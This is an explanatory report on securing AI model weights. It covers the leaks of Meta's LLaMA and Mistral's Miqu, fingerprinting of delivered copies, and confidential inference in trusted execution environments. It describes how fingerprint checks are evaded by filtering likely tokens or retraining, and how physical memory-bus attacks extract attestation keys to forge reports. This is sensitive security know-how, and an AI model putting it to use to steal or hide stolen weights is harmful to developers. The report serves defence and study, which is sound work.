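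The model will still run when the exception expires on 1 February 2028, because the server has no network connection through which Alder could withdraw the key. Someone therefore has to visit the plant then, either to check the server and renew the exception or to remove the model. Software can also enforce an end date, but on an isolated machine it may have to rely on the machine's own clock.

### Why "customer deployments" is too broad

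Suppose Alder has 40 customer sites, of which three have no network link. A single exception for all "customer deployments" would be easier to write, but it would exempt the other 37 sites from central key management even though the reason for the exception does not apply to them. It would also cover next year's model and any new customers without anyone assessing the new risk.

One of the Cloud Security Alliance's tests for exceptions to change procedures is whether the scope stayed within what the approver allowed, for instance specific model versions. An auditor could not do much with a record that gives the scope only as "customer deployments," because that allows almost anything. One of the Alliance's example reasons for exceptions, "customer-delivered models," invites this mistake because it names a category of cases rather than a scope. Alder could reasonably use one standard set of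 compensating controls for all three isolated plants and still keep a short record for each.

### Why a published model needs no expiry date

The Cloud Security Alliance also lists open-source releases as a reason for an exception, and its general process requires every exception to have an end date. If Alder publishes the weld model with an exception that expires after a year, it will then have to renew the exception or start encrypting its own copy again, even though neither affects the thousands of copies that other people have downloaded.

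The Alliance's guidelines suggest a better approach by asking developers to match encryption to each model's sensitivity, with "public" as one of the example levels. Alder can approve the release once, record the hash and date, and reclassify that version as public when the download opens. Its encryption rule then no longer applies to that version, so there is no exception to renew. Version 3.3, which Alder has not published, remains confidential.

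Publication should also trigger a review of the record for Brandt's plant. If the file there is the one Alder published, the locked cabinet no longer keeps the weights secret, though Brandt may still want the cabinet to prevent tampering with the model.

### Is this just paperwork?

A form won't stop a thief, and a company can fill in every field while the seals on its cabinet are broken. The best evidence on when compliance systems work comes from *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of seven US security regimes in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The study also included interviews with experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

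The study found four elements that matter: a capable body in charge, clear security requirements, compliance checks, and consequences for non-compliance. Where one or more were weak, fewer organisations complied and security gaps were more frequent. The study compares whole regimes and does not isolate the effect of exception records, but it partly answers the sceptic. A record makes a departure specific enough to check, but is of little use if nobody checks it or if a failed check has no consequences.

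Voluntary certification is weak on the last point. Mitch and colleagues rate an industry-led scheme for AI developers medium-low on both the security it would achieve and the likelihood of compliance, and they rate government-enforced standards high on both. These ratings are judgements about proposed schemes, not measurements. HITRUST says, as evidence for its certifications, that organisations holding them reported no breaches over a two-year period. That is encouraging, but companies that seek certification are probably more careful to begin with, and the record covers HITRUST's general certificates, not its newer one for AI.

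An auditor who reads only Alder's approved exceptions will miss departures from policy that nobody approved. The Cloud Security Alliance has auditors also start from recent departures and check that someone approved an exception for each. For weights, the auditor could compare the inventory of copies with delivery records and invoices, since a sale missing from the inventory may mean that Alder has lost track of a copy. At Brandt's plant, the auditor would ask for the past year's four inspection reports and compare the seal numbers with those on the cabinet.

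## Restricted copies that leaked: Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024

In the factory example, Alder accepted a small risk that someone at Brandt's plant would copy the weights. Meta and the French company Mistral took the same kind of risk with real models, and both models' weights ended up on public websites. RAND cites these incidents as "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of an irreversible leak of a leading model.

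### How LLaMA got out

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with up to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta offered the weights under a noncommercial research licence and said it would decide case by case on applications from academics, government, civil society and industry laboratories. According to the original *LLaMA* instructions, applicants filled in a Google form, and Meta emailed a signed download link to those it approved. A signed link carries its own authorisation, so anyone who has it can generally use it until it expires or the owner disables it.

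According to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, LLaMA leaked on 3 March 2023, a week after Meta began taking applications for access, when someone posted a torrent on the message board 4chan. Torrent users download files from one another's computers, so there is no central copy to remove. In a statement to VICE, reported in *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta did not deny the leak. It said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended sharing models with researchers.

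Nobody had to break any encryption to use the leaked files. The four models took up 235 gigabytes, and the largest used two bytes per parameter. An engineer who compared the leaked version with Meta's official one told The Verge that they matched.

The leaker also left their own download link in one of the torrent's files by mistake. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn, got tired of waiting for the torrent, looked through the files that had already arrived, and found the link, which still worked. Presser published a script that used it to let anyone download all four models from Meta's servers in about 19 minutes. Meta disabled the link within two hours of Presser's announcement. About 90 minutes later, Presser had put a copy on a Cloudflare storage service and pointed the script there instead.

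### What the takedowns removed

Meta was filing takedown requests by the following week, according to VICE. In its *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, Meta asked the code-sharing site GitHub to remove Presser's project. GitHub applied the request to the original and its copies, 403 repositories in all. The project, as archived in shawwn's *llama-dl*, consisted of a page of instructions and a short script. GitHub had therefore removed only directions to the weights, which were stored on Cloudflare and shared through the torrent.

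Other developers soon built on LLaMA. Stanford researchers used it to make a chatbot called Alpaca. By 19 April, Willison (2023), in *19th April 2023*, was describing LLaVA, a model that can interpret images and was built on Vicuna, another LLaMA derivative. These models didn't necessarily depend on the leak, since a university laboratory could have obtained the weights from Meta with permission. Derivatives make takedowns harder because a retrained model keeps much of what the original learned, but its file has a different hash, so a search for exact copies will miss it.

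In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta to ask how many researchers it had approved and what it had done to prevent a leak (U.S. Senate, 2023). They also asked whether it had considered offering access over a network or in a restricted environment of its own. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, declined to comment, but according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, the company reaffirmed its commitment to open science. Meta then offered the next version, Llama 2, to businesses and individuals as well as researchers. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, still hosts a copy of the smallest original model. The page, *llama 7b*, asks people to use the model only if Meta has approved them.

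### The Mistral copy known as Miqu

Around 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and someone posted a link on 4chan the same day. People noticed that the model expected prompts in Mistral's format and performed unusually well.

Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" copy of an old Mistral model. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reproduces his statement. Quantising a model means storing each weight with fewer bits, which makes the file smaller but reduces the model's quality somewhat. Mistral had made the model by retraining Llama 2, to start working quickly with a few selected customers. Mensch said that the company had distributed it "quite openly", but did not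 describe the terms those customers had accepted.

miqudev's page, *miqu-1-70b*, lists three versions of the model, of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes (16 bits) per parameter, so the largest version used about 5.6 bits per parameter and the smallest about 2.9. Despite this compression, Miqu equalled or beat Mistral's best open model in most early tests, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. This fits RAND's warning that a thief might keep only a few bits of each weight. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examines the same problem for attackers who smuggle weights out of a data centre.

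Mistral did not publicly demand a takedown. Mensch proposed an edit to the Hugging Face page, joking that the uploader "might consider attribution", and the files were still there about a year later. By then people had converted the model back to 16 bits per parameter, which doesn't restore the lost precision but makes further training easier. Others merged it into larger models. One of them, *miquliz 120b GGUF*, carries a warning that it comes from a leaked asset and has no licence. Another merged model's developer, wolfram, argues in *miqu-1-103b-GGUF* that nobody can own the copyright in weights because a machine produced them. If courts agreed, takedown notices like Meta's would lose their legal basis.

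Leaving the files up was probably sensible for Mistral. The model was old, Mistral was already working on better ones, and a takedown would have annoyed the developers it wanted as users. A company whose leaked model could help someone build a weapon would have a much stronger reason to attempt a takedown, though it would be no more likely to succeed.

### Would encryption have stopped either leak?

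Encryption at rest and in transit would not have stopped the LLaMA leak. Meta may well have encrypted its storage and the downloads, but approved researchers needed readable files to run the model. If Meta had sent encrypted files and a key, the leaker could have decrypted them before posting, or posted the key too. A link that expired after one download would have prevented Presser's shortcut but not the torrent.

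The same reasoning applies to Mistral if the employee was authorised to use the model, which is unclear from Mensch's statement. If the file was on a shared drive and the employee had nothing to do with the project, the customer could have prevented the leak by encrypting the file and giving only the project team access to the key. A contract for a delivered model should therefore require encryption and specify which of the customer's staff can decrypt the model.

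The risk of a leak also rises with the number of recipients. Suppose a developer approves 1,000 people, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking the weights. If their decisions are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63 percent. With 20 recipients, it is about 2 percent. Careful vetting can lower each person's chance of leaking the weights, but a research programme open to laboratories worldwide has many people to vet.

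Mistral could have let its early customers use the model over a network, or released the key only to protected hardware that can run the model without exposing its weights. Both options would have suited Meta less, because it wanted researchers to study how LLaMA worked, which sometimes involves reading and changing the weights.

### Marking each customer's copy

A developer that has to hand over readable weights can still try to make each copy traceable. Researchers use different terms for the methods involved. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) uses "fingerprinting" to mean identifying a model by its existing traits, without a secret key, while other researchers also use the word for marks that a developer inserts.

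In one common method, the developer chooses a secret question and an improbable answer, then trains the model briefly until it reliably gives that answer. To check a suspect model, the developer asks it the question and sees whether the reply matches. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes several variants, including one that leaves a statistical pattern in the model's answers on certain subjects. To trace a copy to its recipient, the developer gives each customer's copy different questions and answers and records which customer received which.

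Suppose Alder plants ten pairs in each copy, and an unmarked model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving any one of the planted answers. If Alder accepts five matches out of ten as proof, the chance of a false match is about 252 × (1/1,000)<sup>5</sup>, or one in four trillion, assuming the answers are independent. The mark would also survive the loss of half its pairs. But two customers who compared their copies could see which weights differ, which might help them remove the marks.

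Meta probably did not mark LLaMA's weights in this way, because individually marked copies would not have matched exactly. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* reported that the leaker had left a unique identifier in the model, but Presser's account of a personal download link is more specific. Meta could have looked up that link in its records, but it refused to tell The Verge anything about the leak's origin.

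Mensch did not explain Mistral's watermark or say whether it differed between customers. The watermark may have led Mistral to the customer the leak came from, but Mistral might also have found that customer through ordinary inquiries among a handful of companies.

Researchers can also compare the weights themselves, without any planted mark. Training begins with random numbers, and the units within a layer have no natural order, so unit 17 in one model would resemble unit 17 in a separately trained model only by chance. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that matches each unit in one model with the closest unit in another and checks whether the matches line up. The test correctly identified all 69 pairs of related models in a set of 21, including a pair in which one model had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens. It also confirmed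 that Miqu derives from Llama 2.

Shuffling the units defeats this test, so Zhu and colleagues devised a second one that still works after shuffling and changes of architecture. Both tests can show which model a leaked file came from, but not which customer leaked it if every customer received identical weights.

### Do the marks survive?

Compression and further training can damage a planted mark even when nobody is trying to remove it. *SIF* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, reports a match rate of 0.89 after compression to 8 bits but 0.49 after compression to 4 bits. In *EverTracer* (2025), further training on 6,000 to 52,000 examples reduced detection of one older type of mark to nearly zero.

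Newer methods do better. The marks in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) remained detectable after compression, and most of the models kept them after further training on two datasets. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) describes a mark that spreads a code over many answers, so the developer can still read the code when some answers change. These results mostly concern ordinary modifications, and in each case the researchers were testing their own method.

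Nasery and colleagues tested ten methods against an opponent who runs a stolen model as an online service and wants to hide its origin. Every check failed for eight of the methods, and the failure rates for the other two were 94 and 65 percent. One of the attacks exploits the fact that a planted answer is usually the model's most likely reply. The thief's server blocks the most likely words at the start of each response, and honest users still get useful answers.

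Those attacks matter less when somebody posts the weights publicly, as happened with LLaMA and Miqu, because the developer can download the files and run the model without the thief's filters. A leaker can still alter the weights before posting them. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes MEraser, a training method that aims to erase planted marks while keeping the model useful. A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that a model wasn't stolen.

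A mark that survives identifies whose copy leaked, but not always who leaked it, because a hacker might have stolen the copy from a customer. The developer can investigate, end the contract or sue, and the prospect of this may deter a careless employee. These steps don't delete the copies that strangers have already downloaded.

### Later incidents, and the thefts nobody sees

As of early December 2026, no later leak of a leading model's restricted weights appears to be as well documented. Some reports use "leak" to mean something else. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who reportedly gained access to a hosted model by guessing its location. They could use the model without permission, but there was no report that they had copied its weights. Anthropic could still shut them out, which Meta could not do to people who had downloaded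 LLaMA.

Two public leaks in almost four years are a poor basis for estimating how often models are stolen. Both became known because someone wanted the public to have the model, whereas a spy or competitor would keep the copy secret. Calculating a leak rate would also require a reliable count of deliveries, which is missing. The senators had to ask Meta how many researchers it had approved, and Mistral said only that it had a few customers.

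Both cases also involved readable copies that a developer had chosen to hand over, so they are weak evidence of how often attackers break into the servers behind hosted models. Reporting rules may eventually provide better figures, but California's rule doesn't cover thefts that injure nobody, and even complete reports would omit thefts that developers failed to detect.

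## Running encrypted weights in protected hardware: Anthropic's confidential inference design

Meta and Mistral lost control of their models because other people had readable copies. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is supposed to let someone run a model without having a readable copy of it. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes how to build an AI service around a TEE so that the weights stay hidden even from the machine's owner. The paper presents a reference design and lists its risks, but it does not describe how Anthropic runs its own models.

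### Why a running model needs readable weights

A model produces its answers by multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the results. If an input is 6 and a weight is 0.5, the processor has to get 3. AES encryption turns the 0.5 into what looks like random bits, and multiplying those by 6 gives nonsense. The server therefore has to decrypt the weights before using them, which leaves a readable copy in its memory.

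A TEE still contains a readable copy of the weights, but the hardware limits access to it. The processor blocks every other program from the TEE's memory, including the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical server into several virtual machines). It usually also encrypts whatever it writes to the memory chips. Administrators cannot use debugging tools to pause the program and look inside. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the companies' current versions for servers, each protect a whole virtual machine. This general approach is called confidential computing.

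The hardware can also prove to a remote computer what software it is running. As the TEE starts, the hardware computes hashes of the software it loads, known as measurements, and signs them with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Without this attestation, a developer could not distinguish a TEE from an ordinary server whose owner claims it is one.

### Three parties with different secrets

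The design involves a model owner who has the weights, a data owner who sends the questions, and a service provider who runs the machines. Suppose Alder, the model owner, rents servers from a cloud company, and a hospital uses Alder's model there to summarise patient notes. Alder wants to hide the weights and architecture from the hospital and the cloud company. The hospital wants to hide the notes and summaries from Alder and the cloud company. The cloud company wants to be able to assure them both that it cannot read any of this.

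A service can protect the weights without protecting the user's data, or the reverse. For example, if the cloud company decrypts the hospital's notes before passing them to the TEE, it can read the notes but not the weights.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also intend the design for models that run on a customer's own premises. In that case, the hospital is both the data owner and the service provider, so the party Alder most wants to keep away from the weights has physical access to the server.

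### From source code to answer

With a cloud company as the provider, the procedure would go like this:

1. Alder and the cloud company agree on a program that can load a model and run it. The program contains no secrets, because the cloud company can read its file. Everyone who relies on it can inspect the source code.
2. One of them compiles the program, and the others compile it again and check that they get an identical file. They approve the file's measurements, and on some systems sign them.
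3. Alder puts the weights in ordinary cloud storage under envelope encryption, with the master key in its own key management system.
4. The cloud company's server starts the program in a TEE. The hardware measures the program and the software beneath it. From then on, the program can communicate only through a narrow channel to the host server.
5. The program creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs an attestation report that contains the measurements and the public key.
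6. The key management system checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer and that the measurements match an approved version.
7. If they do, the system decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the temporary public key and sends it back. The host passes this message along but cannot read it.
8. The program decrypts the data key with its private key, and then decrypts the weights inside the protected boundary.
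9. The hospital checks an attestation report too, and encrypts its notes so that only the program can read them. The model writes a summary, and the program encrypts it for the hospital and sends it out. The weights stay inside.

Step 2 repeats the compilation because reading the source code is not enough. Whoever compiles the program could add a few lines that send the weights out, and those lines would not appear in the published source. If an identical build is impossible, the parties can use analysis tools to compare the finished file with the source, but this is harder.

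The temporary key in step 5 ties the report to one running program. Without it, the cloud company could forward a genuine report from a TEE and collect the data key itself.

Attestation proves which program started, but it doesn't prove that the program is free of bugs. When Alder finds a flaw in an old version, it has to remove that version from the approved list. Otherwise an attacker can start the old version, which will still pass attestation, and use the flaw to get at the weights.

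### What Alder still has to trust

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that an attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the server's operating system, the storage and the network. Such an attacker can switch the model off, since confidential computing does not protect availability, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues note in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026). But Alder's weights should remain secret if several other conditions are met.

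| What Alder trusts | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The makers of the processor and accelerator | A hardware flaw exposes the memory, or a thief obtains a key that signs attestation reports |
| The program inside the TEE | A malformed request triggers a bug and lets an attacker run code beside the readable weights |
| Compilers, libraries and other outside software | A compromised supplier plants a backdoor |
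| The key management system and everyone who can change its rules | Someone adds a rule that releases the key outside a TEE |
| The cryptography | An attacker forges an attestation signature or decrypts the stored weights |

The cryptographic risk has become less theoretical. The unpublished discoveries of December 2026 may affect elliptic-curve cryptography, which Intel and AMD use to sign their attestation reports. Someone who could forge those signatures would not need to touch the server.

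The key management system is probably the easiest target in practice. Suppose Alder uses the cloud company's own system, which is convenient because it can already check attestation reports. An attacker who steals an Alder administrator's account can edit the access rule and decrypt the data key from an ordinary laptop, without using the TEE. The cloud company could also bypass its own rules, although the design was meant to let Alder avoid trusting it.

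Alder could instead run the key management system on its own machine, but its engineers would then have to build it securely and write the code that checks attestation reports, where a mistake would be easy to make and hard to notice. Or it could put the system inside a TEE so that the key never leaves protected hardware, as RAND's SL4 effectively requires, but some TEEs have no permanent storage, which makes it awkward to keep a key through a restart.

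The program needs the key only when it loads the weights, so with any of these choices, Alder can keep the key management system disconnected the rest of the time. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest this precaution for particularly risky models.

### Protecting the accelerator directly, or through the processor

GPUs and other AI accelerators are separate from the computer's general-purpose processor, the CPU, so a TEE on the CPU does not by itself protect weights that have moved to a GPU.

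In the cleanest design, the accelerator has its own TEE and attestation. The CPU passes the encrypted weights to the accelerator but cannot read them, because only the accelerator can obtain the key. Alder would not have to trust the CPU or its software with the weights.

NVIDIA's current hardware does not go that far. Its GPUs can isolate their memory and produce attestation reports, but they depend on a protected virtual machine running on an Intel or AMD CPU. According to Gu and colleagues, who studied the H100, that virtual machine holds all the sensitive code and data before the GPU receives them, and has full control over the GPU's configuration. An attacker who breaks into the virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection too. Much of NVIDIA's system is closed, so the researchers had to reconstruct how it works from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages.

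The weights travel between the CPU and the GPU in encrypted form. Normally, the CPU encrypts them into a shared staging area, called a bounce buffer, and the GPU reads them from there. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a newer method in which the GPU reads the protected memory directly over an encrypted link, if both chips support it. The weights are unencrypted in the GPU's own memory, but that memory is in the same sealed package as the processor, and probing it would risk destroying the chip.

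An accelerator without its own protection can be attached to a TEE on the CPU. Either the hardware allows only the TEE to communicate with the accelerator, or the designers treat a whole virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is "not airtight", because the weights travel to the accelerator unencrypted. Protecting a whole virtual machine also puts its operating system inside the boundary, where any bug in it could give an attacker access.

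For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that can block the host computer from accessing their memory, whatever software the host runs. They cite Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that excludes the CPU from the trusted hardware. They also warn that an attacker may be able to combine several permitted operations into one that leaks data, a problem that encryption doesn't solve in any of these designs. One remedy is to allow only fixed, fused sequences of operations checked in advance.

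Support for confidential computing also varies between chips. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists three generations that have it: Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter article by elsiejang1, reported that Google's TPUs did not yet support it, and that Anthropic runs models on TPUs and Amazon's chips as well as NVIDIA's. If a developer runs one model on several kinds of chip, the model is only as well protected as it is on the least secure of them.

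### How much speed it costs

Published slowdowns range from almost nothing to more than a third, largely because of software. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same machine with protection on and off. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports the company's own tests on the slightly newer B300. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested an older GPU in Google's cloud.

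| Source | Hardware | Model and workload | Output speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters; 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out, 32 requests at once | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Same model and workload | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Same model, but only 256 tokens out | 14% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software; 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
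| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, improved software; ten combinations of input and output length | 1.2% median, 6.5% at worst |
| NVIDIA | B300s | Qwen3.5-397B; 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B; 10 requests a second | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B; 5 requests a second | 17% |

(Wang and colleagues give the last two gaps as 17.7 and 21.1 percent, because they divide by the slower speed. The table divides by the normal speed, as the other studies do.)

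The multiplications themselves take about as long as before. One of the two main costs comes from the commands that the CPU sends to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that each command took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 with protection on, a difference of about 12.3. Standard software running the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 sent about 185 commands for each round of tokens:

185 × 12.3 microseconds ≈ 2.3 milliseconds

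That matches the measured delay. A round took 4.5 milliseconds without protection and 6.8 with it, so the model lost a third of its speed. Engineers can avoid most of this delay by recording the commands once and replaying them as a single batch. The 34–39 percent in the table comes from a separate delay, which occurs when software waits for each token to return from the GPU before continuing. A patch removes nearly all of that delay.

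The other main source of slowdown is encrypted traffic between GPUs, which software cannot remove. Using fewer GPUs helps. When Asad and Grunseid moved MiniMax-M2.7 from eight GPUs to four, the slowdown from protection halved and the model kept 94 percent of its speed. Training involves much more of this traffic, and they found that protection made training steps 11 to 13 percent longer at the better settings for two models of just over 40 billion parameters.

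Loading the weights is slower by a larger factor. Data moved from the CPU to a GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second instead of 51.6. If eight GPUs each load an eighth of a one-terabyte model at the same time, the transfer takes about 36 seconds instead of 2.4. The delay matters little for a server that then runs for weeks, but it is a problem for a service that constantly swaps models.

The low slowdown figures come from people with a reason to look for good settings, since NVIDIA sells the hardware and Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai. Wang and colleagues, who work at Mozilla, did not try to find the cause of their slowdowns. They advise reserving 15 to 25 percent extra capacity at first and then measuring, which seems sensible for anyone with similar hardware. On newer machines, the slowdown is now a poor reason to leave an important model's weights unprotected while it runs.

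### Why not compute on encrypted weights?

Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. A computer can add or multiply them without the key, and whoever has the key can decrypt the correct result. A server could then run a model without ever holding readable weights, so nobody would need to trust the hardware with them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that the technique was not yet fast or scalable enough for AI.

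The size of the encrypted numbers gives an idea of the difficulty. In CKKS, a common scheme for this kind of arithmetic, a typical setting packs 32,768 numbers into two lists of 65,536 coefficients, each about 1,500 bits long. The space per number is therefore:

2 × 65,536 × 1,500 bits ÷ 32,768 = 6,000 bits, or 750 bytes

A model with a trillion one-byte weights would grow from 1 terabyte to 750 terabytes. At 183 usable gigabytes per B200, the original fits in the memory of six B200s, while the encrypted version would need about 4,100. Parts of the calculation can use smaller settings, but the computer also has to do arithmetic on much longer numbers, approximate any step that isn't an addition or multiplication, and regularly refresh the results before errors build up. A slowdown of a few percent is small by comparison.

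Another problem would remain even with faster computers. If Alder encrypts the weights with its own key, the model's answers come out encrypted with the same key, and the hospital cannot read them. It would have to send every answer to Alder for decryption, perhaps one token at a time, which defeats much of the purpose of having the model on site. Alder would also see the answers. Worse, the hospital could get Alder to decrypt some of the weights by sending them as if they were an answer.

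### The physical attacks of 2025 and 2026

Researchers published three physical attacks on server TEEs in 2025, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Each requires the attacker to open the server and fit a device between the processor and its memory. Intel acknowledged that WireTap and Battering RAM could expose data protected by SGX, an earlier Intel TEE. That data includes the keys that sign attestation reports. Both attacks worked on servers with an older type of memory.

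TEE.fail, announced in October 2025, extended the threat to current servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report that a hobbyist could build the equipment for the attack from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine with the best possible security rating, "UpToDate". With that key, they could sign reports that an unprotected program was running in a TEE. They also recovered a signing key from a protected virtual machine on one of AMD's newest server processors.

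NVIDIA's protection failed along with Intel's because the GPU depended on the CPU's TEE. Chuang and colleagues combined a genuine attestation report from a GPU in another computer with a forged one for the CPU, and passed the checks while running AI software without protection.

The cause is a compromise in how server processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result, so an observer can recognise repeats and gradually work out secrets. An earlier version of SGX for ordinary PCs avoided this, but it could protect only 512 megabytes, and Intel wanted to protect up to a terabyte. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) concludes that a fix needs new hardware and is not realistic for now. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not repair existing processors with an update.

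Both manufacturers declined to treat the attacks as failures of their products. Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD says the same and announces no fixes in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and it gives the same answer to another physical attack in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. AMD has made at least one exception. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes an attack that needs physical access and could let someone run their own code on the processor's security chip. AMD considered this attack out of scope but began issuing updates in November 2025.

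Chipmakers respond differently to attacks by software alone, because TEEs are supposed to stop a malicious administrator. AMD released fixes for a flaw that let a hypervisor interfere with a protected virtual machine, according to its *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) concerns a way for a cloud company to infer some of what a protected program is doing from the program's use of shared parts of the processor. Intel says programmers can prevent this by following its guidance, so Alder's engineers also have to follow that guidance correctly.

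The most worrying software attack targets an older AMD server processor, the EPYC Milan. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract the root secret from which the chip derives its attestation key, without physical access. An attacker with that secret could sign false attestation reports for that chip. If a developer accepts attestation from any genuine AMD processor, however old, its security depends on the weakest processor it accepts.

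### When the customer has the machine

Intel and AMD have a fair point about cloud data centres, which have guards and cameras and let few people open a server. A technician who attached a strange device to one would take a considerable risk. A TEE there still protects Alder's weights from hackers and remote administrators, who far outnumber the people able to open a server.

Manufacturers of server TEEs assume that the operator will keep attackers away from the hardware. That assumption fails at the hospital, because the operator is the party from which Alder is hiding the weights. The hospital can work on the server undisturbed in a back room for a month. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, aims to make attacks on TEEs not worthwhile for an attacker. TEEs that can be broken with equipment costing under $1,000 do not meet that aim for a model that cost tens of millions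 to train, even allowing for the skill involved. They also fall short of the resistance to physical attacks that RAND asks for at SL4.

Most hospitals would never try this. The danger is greater with a competitor, a foreign government or a customer whose staff a spy could bribe.

Sakurai's proposal, TEE Anchor, shows how much the protection depends on who has the machine. Every server processor with a TEE has a unique identity number, and the organisation that manages the server signs a certificate for that number. Checking the certificate along with the attestation report adds about five milliseconds. Intel and AMD offer similar schemes for their own processors. Alder could then refuse to send its key to a machine outside a reputable data centre, even if the machine's attestation report looks valid. But a certificate from the hospital would prove only that the server belongs to the hospital,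 which Alder already knew. Sakurai's proposal also excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines.

Checking the identity number is still worthwhile for a delivered model. If Alder's key management system accepts any up-to-date Intel processor, a thief can buy one, extract its attestation key at home and request the weights from there. Accepting only the processor that Alder installed forces the thief to attack that particular server, which Alder can at least protect with seals, alarms and inspections. Alder should also let each server decrypt only the models its customer has licensed, so that a successful attack on the hospital's server does not expose Alder's other models.

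For a model too valuable to risk this way, Alder could require that the hospital's dedicated server be kept in a data centre that hospital staff cannot enter. The hospital would still have its own machine and could still keep its patient notes secret from Alder. However, it would need a network connection to reach the model, and customers often ask for a delivered model because they cannot have such a connection.

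## Delivering encrypted weights to a customer: the Weight Custody Manifest

A missing network connection is only one reason customers want a model on their own equipment. Hospitals and banks hold data they may not be allowed to send elsewhere. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* argues that such customers otherwise face a poor choice between running an open model themselves and sharing private data with a cloud-hosted one. Governments also care whose law applies. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything*, an opinion piece in favour of open-weight models, points out that the US CLOUD Act can oblige a provider to disclose data wherever its servers are. Keeping the same model may matter just as much. The same piece notes that a company that has tested a model on hundreds of its own cases doesn't want the provider to replace it and make the company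 test again.

In return, the developer loses much of the control it has over a hosted model, including the power to update it at will or close the account of a customer who stops paying. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports a warning from Microsoft and NVIDIA that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable" once other organisations hold the weights. The warning concerned open-weight models, but a readable copy on one hospital's server creates the same problem on a smaller scale.

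### Proprietary models on customers' machines

At least two developers use protected hardware to avoid giving customers readable copies of their weights. According to NVIDIA, Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXAI and the computer maker Dell use it to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises. Deepgram, which makes speech models, does the same with the security company Fortanix for customers in regulated industries. NVIDIA describes Deepgram's weights as encrypted "throughout active inference", which is imprecise because the GPU's own memory holds them unencrypted.

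NVIDIA also publishes a general design for such deliveries, last updated on 1 June 2026. The developer builds and signs a complete virtual machine, including the software that runs the model, and encrypts the weights. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the developer then loads the keys, and the rules for releasing them, into a key management system on the customer's premises. The customer starts the virtual machine, which receives the key only after the CPU, the GPU and the software all pass attestation.

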